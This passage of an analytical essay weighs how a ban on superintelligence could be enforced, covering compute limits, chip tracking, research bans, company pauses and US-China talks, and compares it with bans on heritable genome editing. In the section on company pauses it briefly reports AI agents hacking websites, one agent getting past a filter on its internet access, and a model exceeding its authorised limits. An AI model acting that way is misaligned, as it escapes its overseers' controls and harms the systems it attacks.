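The studies agree on a lot, but they aren't independent. Aaron Scher helped write three of them, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, helped write both the RAND paper and the one by Harack and colleagues. Baker and colleagues also address an easier problem than enforcing the MIRI agreement, because they only consider projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 10^25 FLOP, ten times MIRI's upper limit. Their findings are therefore more encouraging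 for the American bill, which sets its threshold for advanced AI at 10^25 FLOP, than for a treaty that tries to control groups of 17 chips.

Using several methods together would make detection more likely. If each of the three methods that rely on people had a 30 percent chance of exposing a secret project, the chance that at least one did would be about 66 percent. Adding three technical methods with the same chance would raise it to about 88 percent. These figures are too optimistic because they treat the methods as independent. For example, a police state that could frighten its scientists into lying to interviewers could also frighten them out of becoming whistleblowers.

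These studies' estimates of when the technology could be ready depend on governments starting the work, and so far the dates have mostly moved later. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought secure tracking inside chips was at least two years away. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and expected it to take another two to five years. In April 2026, Harack still thought a robust system needed a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

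### How better training methods weaken the limits

Compute thresholds become less useful as training methods improve. At the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite, training a given model in five years will take about 1/240 (1/3^5) of the compute it takes today. Someone could then use 16 H100s for a week, within the 10^22 FLOP limit and without needing approval, to train a model that would take 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP today. That is more than twice the agreement's threshold for prohibited training.

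Regulators could lower the limits to keep up, but the allowance of 16 chips would have to fall below one chip within three years. After five years it would be about a fifteenth of an H100, which a good gaming computer can match. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months. Their 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months, which makes a big difference over several years:

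| Halving time | Yearly improvement | Value of the same compute after five years | Time until 10^22 FLOP does the work of 10^24 today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | About 19 times as much | About 8 years |
| 8 months | About 3-fold | About 240 times as much | About 4 years |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | About 4,200 times as much | Under 3 years |

Even the slowest of these rates would undermine the limits within a decade, while the MIRI drafters want a halt that could last several decades. Progress can also come in jumps, as it did with the transformer, and regulators might get no warning of the next one. Delay before signing would also weaken the limits, making them nine times looser after two years at the threefold rate. When Scher and colleagues published their proposal in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still called it technically sufficient "if implemented today".

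This is why the drafters want to restrict research as well as training. Governments that don't want to police private computers have a reason to police research instead, although many scientists would find that just as objectionable.

### Checking a ban on research

The MIRI agreement would forbid people to conduct, publish, teach or fund prohibited research. Banning publication is probably the most effective of these measures, because researchers build on each other's papers and need publications to advance their careers. In *Why a research ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that making it illegal to publish better AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all companies. They admit that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some might share results through an underground network.

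The 99.9 percent is a guess, and the number of people in the remaining 0.1 percent depends on how many could do the research. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named in announcements and papers from six leading AI developers. Allowing for companies that don't publish such lists, they estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff. If 0.1 percent of those continued, that would be five people. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and 0.1 percent of them would be 70. Few of them would be capable of a major discovery, but the paper that introduced the transformer had only eight authors.

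To find such people, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on forbidden topics or were working on closely related ones. Governments would track where these researchers worked, and auditors would work inside high-risk organisations such as former AI laboratories. The agreement would also protect whistleblowers and offer them and their families asylum abroad.

Interviews would probably catch careless individuals more often than state projects. The agreement lets a researcher's own government oversee the interview so that foreign officials don't mistreat the researcher, but a scientist on a secret government project is unlikely to confess in front of an official from that government.

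Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a large project than a small one. If each member had a 1 percent chance of reporting the project, the chance that someone would report it would be about 99 percent with 500 members but only about 5 percent with five. Even the estimate for the large project may be too hopeful, given how long the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed secret. Members of a secret AI project might be more willing to report it if they thought it could kill their families, although people who believed that might not have joined.

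The agreement includes one useful check that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers could use only methods from an approved list, and inspectors would read the code before the run began. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. But inspectors would not read the code for runs below 10^22 FLOP, where a researcher could test many ideas.

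These problems make the research ban the weakest part of the plan. Harack and colleagues think checks that rely on people are too unreliable to support an agreement by themselves, and a ban on research would depend almost entirely on them. Inspectors can recount chips if they doubt the first count, but they have no list of ideas to check against. Intelligence agencies would probably notice a large effort with many researchers and chips. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary hardware, working on a different approach to AI, would be much harder to find.

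A ban that some researchers evaded could still delay progress by many years. If it slowed the improvement in training methods from threefold to 1.2-fold a year, it would be about 25 years, instead of about four, before 10^22 FLOP could do the work that 10^24 does today. Because people doing forbidden research wouldn't publish it, regulators couldn't be sure of the real rate. They could test the models from approved training runs and lower the limits if those models were improving too fast, but the tests would reveal little about a group that had found a better method and kept it secret.

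## How governments and AI companies have responded to calls for restraint

Inspectors can count chips and read code only if governments and companies let them in. What governments and companies did in 2025 and 2026 gives some idea of whether they would, but people asked them for three different things. A prohibition would stop work towards superintelligence. A slowdown would let the work continue more slowly, usually to give safety research time to catch up. In a risk dialogue, rivals exchange warnings and testing methods without having to slow down.

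Reports often confuse calls to keep AI under human control with calls to restrain its development. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, a Future of Life Institute press release, describes world leaders at the United Nations as calling to "rein in" a superintelligence race. In the declaration they adopted that week, 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, said that AI must stay under human control. A government could sign that and still want its own companies to build superintelligence as fast as possible, if it believed they could control it.

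### The Statement on Superintelligence

The clearest call for a prohibition is the Future of Life Institute's one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry.

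People this different could agree partly because the statement is short. It doesn't set a compute limit, explain what should happen to a country that refuses, or define "broad consensus". If consensus means nine in ten researchers, a sceptical minority could keep the prohibition in place for decades, while a simple majority might lift it fairly soon. The cloning talks broke down over details like these, so a long list of signatures is only weak evidence that a treaty is near.

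In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt, a Labour member of the House of Lords, argues that governments could go further. He says the leading military powers would endanger themselves by racing, because they could lose control of their own weapons. He points to a nuclear treaty of the 1980s and to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98 percent of countries have ratified. He wants Britain to lead, as it did on IVF rules, though its government opposes a ban.

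The precedents are more mixed than Hunt suggests. He seems to mean the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based medium-range missiles. It worked for many years, but the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. Both countries had also built the missiles before they agreed to destroy them, which would be too late for superintelligence.

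### Company pledges and pauses

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

A company can reasonably argue that stopping alone would just give the lead to a less careful rival. But if every company paused only when it had a significant lead, there would be hardly any pauses. At most one company could have such a lead at a time, and it would start again when a rival got close.

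Hunt reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also said in Davos in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit. His position is consistent with an assurance game. But it requires nothing of DeepMind while nobody else is stopping, so it doesn't prove that the company would pause if the others did.

OpenAI has paused some of its work without waiting for rivals to do the same. In August 2026, after its agents hacked Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

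In September an agent in training got past a filter meant to limit its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI then said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause instead to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Soon afterwards Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

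| What the company did in 2026 | How long | What it gave up | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning | Two weeks | Progress on its latest models | Very little |
| OpenAI paused work with tools on its most capable models | Until it was confident in extra safeguards | Training, testing and use of those models | Very little |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Sales of the new model | Whether customers could use it |
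| Anthropic delayed the first stage of training new models | Six weeks | Time against its rivals | Very little |

Pauses in training matter most for a ban and are the hardest to check. Anyone can see whether a company has released a model, but a company that said it had stopped training could continue in its own data centres, and outsiders would probably find out only if an employee told them.

The financial cost is hard to estimate, but lost time gives a rough measure of the loss. The MIRI drafters estimate that the United States has a six-month lead. A two-week pause would use up about 8 percent of that lead, and a six-week delay about 23 percent. The actual loss may be smaller because the company's other work continues.

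It may also be smaller because rivals learn from each other's models. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) describes a warning from American security agencies that Chinese developers had been "distilling" models such as Claude and GPT, which means training their own models on those models' answers. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation. If Chinese companies do depend on American models, an American pause would slow them down too.

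OpenAI's pauses are evidence against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible, because the company halted work it wanted to do while rivals were close behind. But it stopped because its own systems had misbehaved, it chose when to start again, and the pauses with a known length lasted weeks. Like the biologists at Asilomar, it was looking for a safe way to continue. A superintelligence ban would require companies to stop for decades, including those that had never had an accident.

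### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He predicted that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet unless researchers agreed to slow down. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first proposal.

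Rivals received Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow AI development more favorably than the theory of an unstoppable race would predict. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to admit outside evaluators as well, while Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". But ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model on its own. Employees of AI companies have also addressed the subject in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

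Evaluators inside a company could see whether it had really stopped a training run, which would fix the main weakness of the pauses so far, but a company that invites them in voluntarily can also ask them to leave. Altman's and Amodei's promises were about evaluators. Agreeing on a speed of development would be much harder, because a company that was behind would want to catch up first. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may also break competition law unless the government gives them permission.

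Meta's position may be shifting. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote a proposal to deter superintelligence through sabotage, published an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving" in November 2026. According to VOA, he found it "hard to imagine" that people could keep control of a system a thousand times smarter than they are. He wanted researchers to depart from the "default path", a much weaker request than asking them to stop.

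Amodei did not ask for a ban either. His essay said that pacing AI globally would require China's help, but it also called for the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This made cooperation more difficult, because to Beijing the combination looks like a request to accept second place permanently. There is still a sensible argument for it. A country that is well ahead can slow down without being overtaken, so protecting the lead could allow more time for safety work.

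KPBS reports that China's foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The ministry's spokesman also said that all parties should work together to promote the "open and inclusive development" of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). China rejected a slowdown that would preserve an American advantage. It might also reject one on equal terms, but the American government has not offered one. President Trump called the efforts to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

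### What the United States and China have agreed

China and the United States were already arranging to talk about AI. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported in May, after Trump's visit to Beijing, that both governments worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing it. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the American think tank CSIS, noted that Beijing had announced the dialogue but Washington had issued no similar statement. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described China getting ahead as America's biggest risk from AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

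By 24 September, U.S. and Chinese officials had met to discuss AI. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls this the countries' first AI dialogue, but Biden administration officials had held talks with their Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024. Talks can therefore lapse when a government changes. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that before seeing Xi Jinping on 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way, though this is Trump's account of China's position.

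At the September summit, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November, and to open a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

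A warning could still prevent a disaster. Suppose AI agents escape from an American company and start attacking Chinese banks. Beijing might assume that Washington ordered the attack and retaliate. A quick warning could establish that no government was responsible. Establishing this made players in RAND's rogue-AI exercise willing to cooperate. The warning would work only if the Americans admitted that they had lost control and the Chinese believed them.

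Bessent described a slightly broader plan in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that the two countries should have "no illusions" about their differences.

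Exchanging test methods would help prepare for a treaty, because two governments can't forbid dangerous systems until they agree on how to recognise them. But it wouldn't let either government test the other's models. Each side would also have to decide how much to reveal, since a rival could learn what to aim for from a good test for a dangerous ability.

### Human control of military decisions

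Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he presented this as unrelated to the competition over AI. He also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

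No written statement from the talks includes the understanding, according to VOA. Xi's published remarks were more general. He said the two countries should work together against the safety risks of AI and make sure it "always remains under human control" (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The main evidence for a specific military commitment is therefore one American official's description of it.

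Even as Bessent described it, the commitment is vague. If an AI system recommends 200 targets an hour and one officer has to approve them all, the officer has 18 seconds for each. The machine is then making most of the decisions, even though a human is involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make.

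Compliance would also be very hard to check, because a missile looks the same from a satellite whether or not an officer approved its launch. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The understanding limits how armies use AI without limiting how capable AI becomes, so both countries could comply fully and still build superintelligence.

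In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding goes further, according to Bessent, and covers all major military action.

Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump sounded more open to a slowdown, saying that superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) treats this as a significant change, since he had insisted that regulation would help China win. No details followed about what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. The day before, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*, he had told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. The two positions are compatible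 if he wants a private arrangement with Xi and no international agency, but a ban would eventually need both an agreement with Xi and an agency.

Recent accidents may have helped change his mind. KJZZ reports that he was under pressure from growing technology outages and had replaced the White House cyber director. Daily Sabah says that OpenAI's agents had hacked into an Australian government portal and that other laboratories had reported similar incidents.

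### Early arms control or continued competition

The hopeful view is that arms control often starts like this. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. Less than two months later, they and Britain signed a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Americans and Soviets remained bitter rivals throughout, so competition between the United States and China over AI doesn't show that their talks are pointless. Scher and colleagues propose a similar start. Fudan University (2026), in a commentary from its AI governance centre in Shanghai, calls the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising".

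The governments' actions support the discouraging view at least as strongly. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department issued a rule that further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. It took effect on the day the presidents met. After the summit Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins", using his term for AI, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The article also quotes Cui Fan, a Chinese economist, who thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

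China may have its own reasons to talk without agreeing to much. In *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), the Taiwanese scholar Kuo Yu-jen says that Beijing's aim was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese official, says China has learned to fulfil its promises step by step. Delay suits China if it expects to catch up. China takes a similar view of nuclear weapons. Global Times considers three-way negotiations unfair while the American and Russian arsenals are so much larger than China's. If Beijing reasons the same way about AI, it will resist a freeze until it has caught up, and by then Washington may be less willing to offer one.

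The chip restrictions can give officials practice in tracking advanced chips and finding out who rents them, which inspectors would need to do under a future ban. Trump also says he won't let American companies build data centres abroad, which would leave fewer countries to inspect. But the restrictions encourage China to build its own chip industry, as Trump admits, and that would make monitoring harder.

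A hotline is weak evidence for either view, because even a government that would never accept limits wants to avoid an accidental war. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a government is willing to accept real limits on AI, and that a willing government is certain to set up a hotline while an unwilling one is 80 percent likely to. Seeing the hotline then raises the chance that the government is willing only to about 24 percent. Letting foreign inspectors into a data centre would be much stronger evidence. If a willing government had a 50 percent chance of doing that and an unwilling one 5 percent, the estimate would rise from 20 to about 71 percent. So far neither government has announced a concession that large.

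Smaller countries want more restraint than the United States and China have offered. During the United Nations meetings in September, the secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing", and the leaders of France and Finland pressed for stronger controls. In November the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, called the lack of global rules an "enormous risk". These governments can't stop an American or Chinese training run, but AI companies want access to their customers. Aguirre proposes that they close their markets to companies that fail to meet basic safety requirements. That could make companies more careful about what they sell, but it would put less pressure on a project that a great power funded itself.

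Even if the hopeful view is right, arms control may be too slow. After setting up their hotline, the United States and the Soviet Union took nine years to agree on the first limits on their long-range nuclear missiles, in 1972. If AI training methods kept improving threefold each year, after nine years developers could train an equally capable model with about 1/20,000 of the compute. A treaty that took that long to negotiate would have to cover computers that nobody now thinks are powerful enough to count.

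## How existing bans on human enhancement have held

Nobody has yet had to enforce a ban on superintelligence, but bans on human enhancement have been in force for decades, and people have broken some of them. Germany has forbidden heritable genome editing since 1991, long before anyone could do it precisely. Sports authorities have tested athletes for drugs since the 1960s.

### What the laws forbid

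The main international law on heritable editing is the Oviedo Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 1997. It lets doctors change a person's genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if they don't aim to change the genomes of that person's descendants. It therefore forbids heritable editing even for medical purposes. The convention covers 29 European countries, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*. It has no inspectors, and each member sets its own penalties. Britain and Germany never signed it, though both have national laws on heritable editing.

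*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the policies of 106 countries. None explicitly permitted starting a pregnancy with edited embryos, eggs or sperm. Seventy prohibited it, and five more prohibited it with possible exceptions. Three had policies too unclear to classify, and the other 28 had no policy on it.

Rules on laboratory research were much looser. Nineteen countries prohibited editing embryos that would not be used to start a pregnancy, four prohibited it with exceptions, and 11 permitted it. Most of the rest had no specific policy.

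News reports still use the figure of 70. For example, *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) refers to "the law in 70 countries". If the figure comes from the survey by Baylis and colleagues, "law" is too strong, because they also counted guidelines and professional codes. A doctor who ignores a guideline may lose a job or a grant but won't necessarily go to prison.

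Germany, Canada and Australia are among the countries that have put the prohibition into statute, as The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* (2024) notes. The rules in five countries with major research programmes show how much the details vary:

| Country | Editing embryos in a laboratory | Starting a pregnancy | Longest prison term for starting a pregnancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Forbidden | Forbidden | 10 years |
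| Germany | Forbidden | Forbidden | 5 years |
| Britain | Allowed with a licence, for up to 14 days | Forbidden | 10 years |
| China | Allowed under guidelines, for up to 14 days | Forbidden | 7 years |
| United States | Allowed with private money in most states | Blocked through the drug regulator | None specific to embryo editing |

The American ban is the most fragile of these because it is part of an annual spending bill. A company that wants to test a new treatment on people applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and can normally start after 30 days unless the agency objects. Since December 2015, Congress has forbidden the FDA to spend money reviewing applications that involve heritable changes to embryos (Cohen and Adashi, 2016, *The FDA is Prohibited From Going Germline*). If the agency had only left such an application unread, the trial might have become legal by default.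 The current wording prevents this by barring the FDA from receiving the application and stating that it can't take effect.

Congress has to renew the restriction every year. In 2019 a House committee had to put it back into a draft bill (Wagner, *House Appropriators Include Historic Rider to Restrict Gene Editing Review at FDA*). The bill for 2027, which passed the House in June 2026, keeps it (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026), *Riders on the Storm Part 1*). American companies can edit any number of embryos as long as nobody tries to start a pregnancy, so the House Appropriations Committee exaggerates when it describes the provision as prohibiting the editing of heritable genes.

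The Dickey-Wicker Amendment, a separate measure from 1996, bars federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos. The threat of losing federal grants helped keep American biologists to the Asilomar rules, but the amendment removes that threat for embryo researchers who can't get those grants and gives private investors more influence over their work.

### The He Jiankui case

In 2003, China's health ministry banned fertility clinics from manipulating the genes of eggs, sperm or embryos for reproduction. But no criminal law dealt specifically with embryo editing when He Jiankui, a scientist at a university in Shenzhen, began recruiting couples in 2017.

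In each couple the man had HIV. He Jiankui wanted to disable a gene called CCR5, which most strains of the virus need in order to enter cells. Clinics could already protect the babies from their fathers' infection by washing the sperm, so the edit wasn't needed for that. The embryos were healthy, and he was trying to make them more resistant to HIV than most people are. His experiment was therefore arguably enhancement as well as a breach of the rules on editing.

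Investigators from Guangdong province found that He Jiankui had forged an ethics approval. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so he arranged for other men to take the fathers' blood tests.

Several people outside He Jiankui's team knew about the project. Michael Deem, who had supervised He's doctorate at Rice University in Texas, told the Associated Press that he had been present when some of the participants gave their consent. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of a pregnancy by email in April 2018. Mello replied that he disapproved, but he remained an adviser for months. Other American scientists said afterwards that they had advised against the experiment. None of these people made it public. Their silence suggests that whistleblowers may not reliably expose secret AI projects, although these scientists may not have known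 whom to tell. In 2021 a World Health Organization committee recommended a confidential way to report such work.

*MIT Technology Review* revealed the experiment on 25 November 2018, after finding it in a Chinese register of clinical trials. The twins had already been born, and no inspector had detected the work. He Jiankui had also prepared videos and given the Associated Press an interview, because he planned to announce his success around the time of an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong. A scientist who did not want fame might never have been caught.

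In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally. It sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. The court also confirmed that a third gene-edited child had been born from a second pregnancy. The punishment was fairly severe, but it came more than a year after the first births and could not help the children.

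*Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* describes how leading Chinese ethicists responded in 2019 with six proposals, including registration and monitoring of such work. In 2021 China made it a specific crime to implant an edited or cloned embryo, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. The law removed any doubt that this was criminal. It did less to help detect violations, since someone willing to forge an ethics approval would be very unlikely to register a forbidden pregnancy.

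### Calls for a moratorium

The organisers of the Hong Kong summit condemned the experiment and said the risks were too great to allow clinical trials "at this time". In the same statement, they said it was time to define a responsible path towards such trials. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, a review of declarations by professional bodies, found that most had also expressly opposed heritable editing for the time being.

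In 2019 a group that included Eric Lander and two scientists who helped develop CRISPR editing, Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, called for a moratorium on heritable editing while supporting laboratory research on embryos. In May 2025 three organisations, including the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, called for a ten-year international moratorium. Many of their members develop treatments for living patients, so they have both professional and ethical reasons to avoid another scandal. But these organisations can't punish a doctor in a country that ignores them.

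The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that campaigns against heritable editing and helped carry out the policy survey, thinks the number of national prohibitions makes a global agreement possible. *Global Governance of Human Genome Editing* (2021) also finds that countries agree heritable editing shouldn't go ahead now, but expects them to disagree if it proves safe and effective. Both could be right, because a treaty is easiest to sign while no government thinks it is giving anything up, but one signed then may be weak when the technology improves.

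One scientist did hold back after a government objected. In 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a Russian geneticist, said he wanted to edit embryos for deaf couples so that their children could hear. Russia's health ministry called clinical use premature, and he is not known to have started a pregnancy. He had been open about his plans and said he would seek approval, so his case shows that regulators can restrain someone who asks permission, but not that they can find someone who goes ahead without it.

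### Companies that want to edit embryos

By 2025, three American startups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, had shown interest in using edited embryos for pregnancies. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and that one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics.

Origin's scientists take stem cells from embryos donated by families with inherited diseases and test which editing tools correct the mutation safely. Tie told NPR that she hopes to collect enough evidence to persuade Congress to lift its restriction on the FDA (*This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy*, 2026). Origin has more reason to lobby against the ban than to break it secretly, because it would need a legal market to sell embryo editing to thousands of families.

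Tie says she wants only to prevent disease. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at Berkeley, told NPR that the companies are really in the business of "baby improvement". Some people in the field do want enhancement. In June 2025, according to Undark, about 100 scientists, investors and prospective parents met in Berkeley and discussed making people smarter and stronger as well as healthier. The venue was the home base of a community known for worrying about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore not unusual in wanting to stop superintelligence while supporting enhancement, and an alliance between supporters of the two bans would be hard to build.

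### What base editing has and hasn't fixed

Safety was the most widely shared reason for banning edited babies, so better techniques could weaken support for the bans. In June 2026 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University released a preprint, not yet reviewed by other scientists, titled *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The preprint compared base editing with the older CRISPR-Cas9 technique at the same places in the genome.

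Human embryos are bad at repairing the cuts that CRISPR-Cas9 makes through both strands of DNA, and earlier studies had found missing or damaged chromosomes in up to half of the cells. The team examined 117 cells from base-edited embryos and found both targeted chromosomes intact in every one.

But seven of the nine embryos that the team checked cell by cell were mosaics, meaning their cells didn't all have the same edit. This was probably because the fertilised eggs had already copied their chromosomes when the team injected the editor, so it had four copies of the gene to change instead of two and often missed some.

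Mosaic embryos are hard to test. A clinic usually removes a few cells from the outer layer of the embryo, which becomes the placenta. If a tenth of an embryo's cells contain a harmful change, a test of five randomly chosen cells would miss it 59 percent of the time (0.9^5). The real test could be even less reliable, because the cells that form the child may differ from those that form the placenta.

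The editor also changed DNA in the wrong places. A short piece of RNA guides it to its target, and one of the team's two guides led to stray edits at 11 of 14 suspected sites. At the worst site, about 37 percent of the DNA sequences the team read contained the edit. The other guide produced almost no stray edits, so researchers could avoid much of the problem by testing guides first.

Unexpectedly, none of the 19 embryos developed beyond the first few days when the team injected the editor as RNA instructions. When the team injected the finished protein instead, about a third reached a later stage. Nobody yet knows why the RNA stopped development, which suggests that human embryos could react to editing in other ways scientists haven't thought to look for.

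Three of the researchers work for Genomic Prediction, a company that tests embryos for fertility clinics. Egli told The New York Times (2026) that "we're not saying this is going to be used tomorrow". But Amander Clark, a developmental biologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Hunt that six years earlier she had considered editing human embryos a "non-starter", and that the new work made therapeutic use seem possible again.

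### Arguments for and against allowing it

Cathy Tie calls embryo editing a "moral imperative" and wants public funding and a legal route to clinical use, according to *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie* on the Italian site TecnoAndroid. She argues that patients should be allowed to choose medical treatment that can safely prevent a disease.

Nicole Ezra's experience, which she described to NPR, shows why a family might want this. She has an inherited condition that causes bowel growths that can become cancerous, and surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was 13. After several rounds of IVF, she and her husband Asaf had one embryo without the mutation, and she lost that pregnancy. They have invested in Origin and given it three of their affected embryos for research.

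On average, half the embryos of a couple like the Ezras inherit the mutation. If they have four embryos, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all four inherit it. In principle, editing could roughly double the number of usable embryos. Jerabek and colleagues also think editing could help in this way, because the chance of a birth after embryo testing is low.

The benefit would be much smaller with the present technique. If only two of every nine edited embryos had the same edit in all their cells, editing four affected embryos would produce about one that was uniformly edited. A clinic that followed the Columbia team's timing would also have to edit the healthy embryos, exposing them to a risk for no benefit. The team injected the editor at fertilisation or soon afterwards, days before a clinic can usually test for a mutation.

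Editing is most useful when every embryo would inherit the disease, for instance because both parents have two copies of a harmful variant. Such couples are very rare. Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, thinks embryo testing already meets most of the need. He also warns that other treatments had shown no sign of danger before people died in early trials.

A mistake in heritable editing could also affect the child's descendants. Researchers can study embryos for 14 days and animals for several generations, but they can't be sure how an edited person will age until edited people have grown old. A ban that lasts until heritable editing is proven safe could therefore last indefinitely, unless regulators accept weaker evidence. Supporters would say that IVF carried the same uncertainty, which doctors accepted because parents had no other way to have a child. Most parents who might want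 editing could have a child without it.

Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, told NPR that Origin is giving people false hope and that a mistake could set back the whole field. Katie Hasson, who runs the Center for Genetics and Society, worries more about what happens if editing works, because some investors want to use it to engineer better people. A law that limits editing to serious diseases may be hard to defend once clinics have the equipment and staff.

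### Going abroad

The Adam Smith Institute's *The implications of designer babies* argues that banning the technology in one country creates the inequality that opponents fear, because only the rich can travel to get it. This is a good objection to relying on national bans alone, but it could also support an international ban, which would leave the rich no country to travel to for the technology.

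*The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Preventive had looked into working in the United Arab Emirates. R. Alta Charo, a specialist in bioethics law who advises companies and government agencies, told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism". No birth from such tourism has been confirmed, but something similar has already happened with another procedure.

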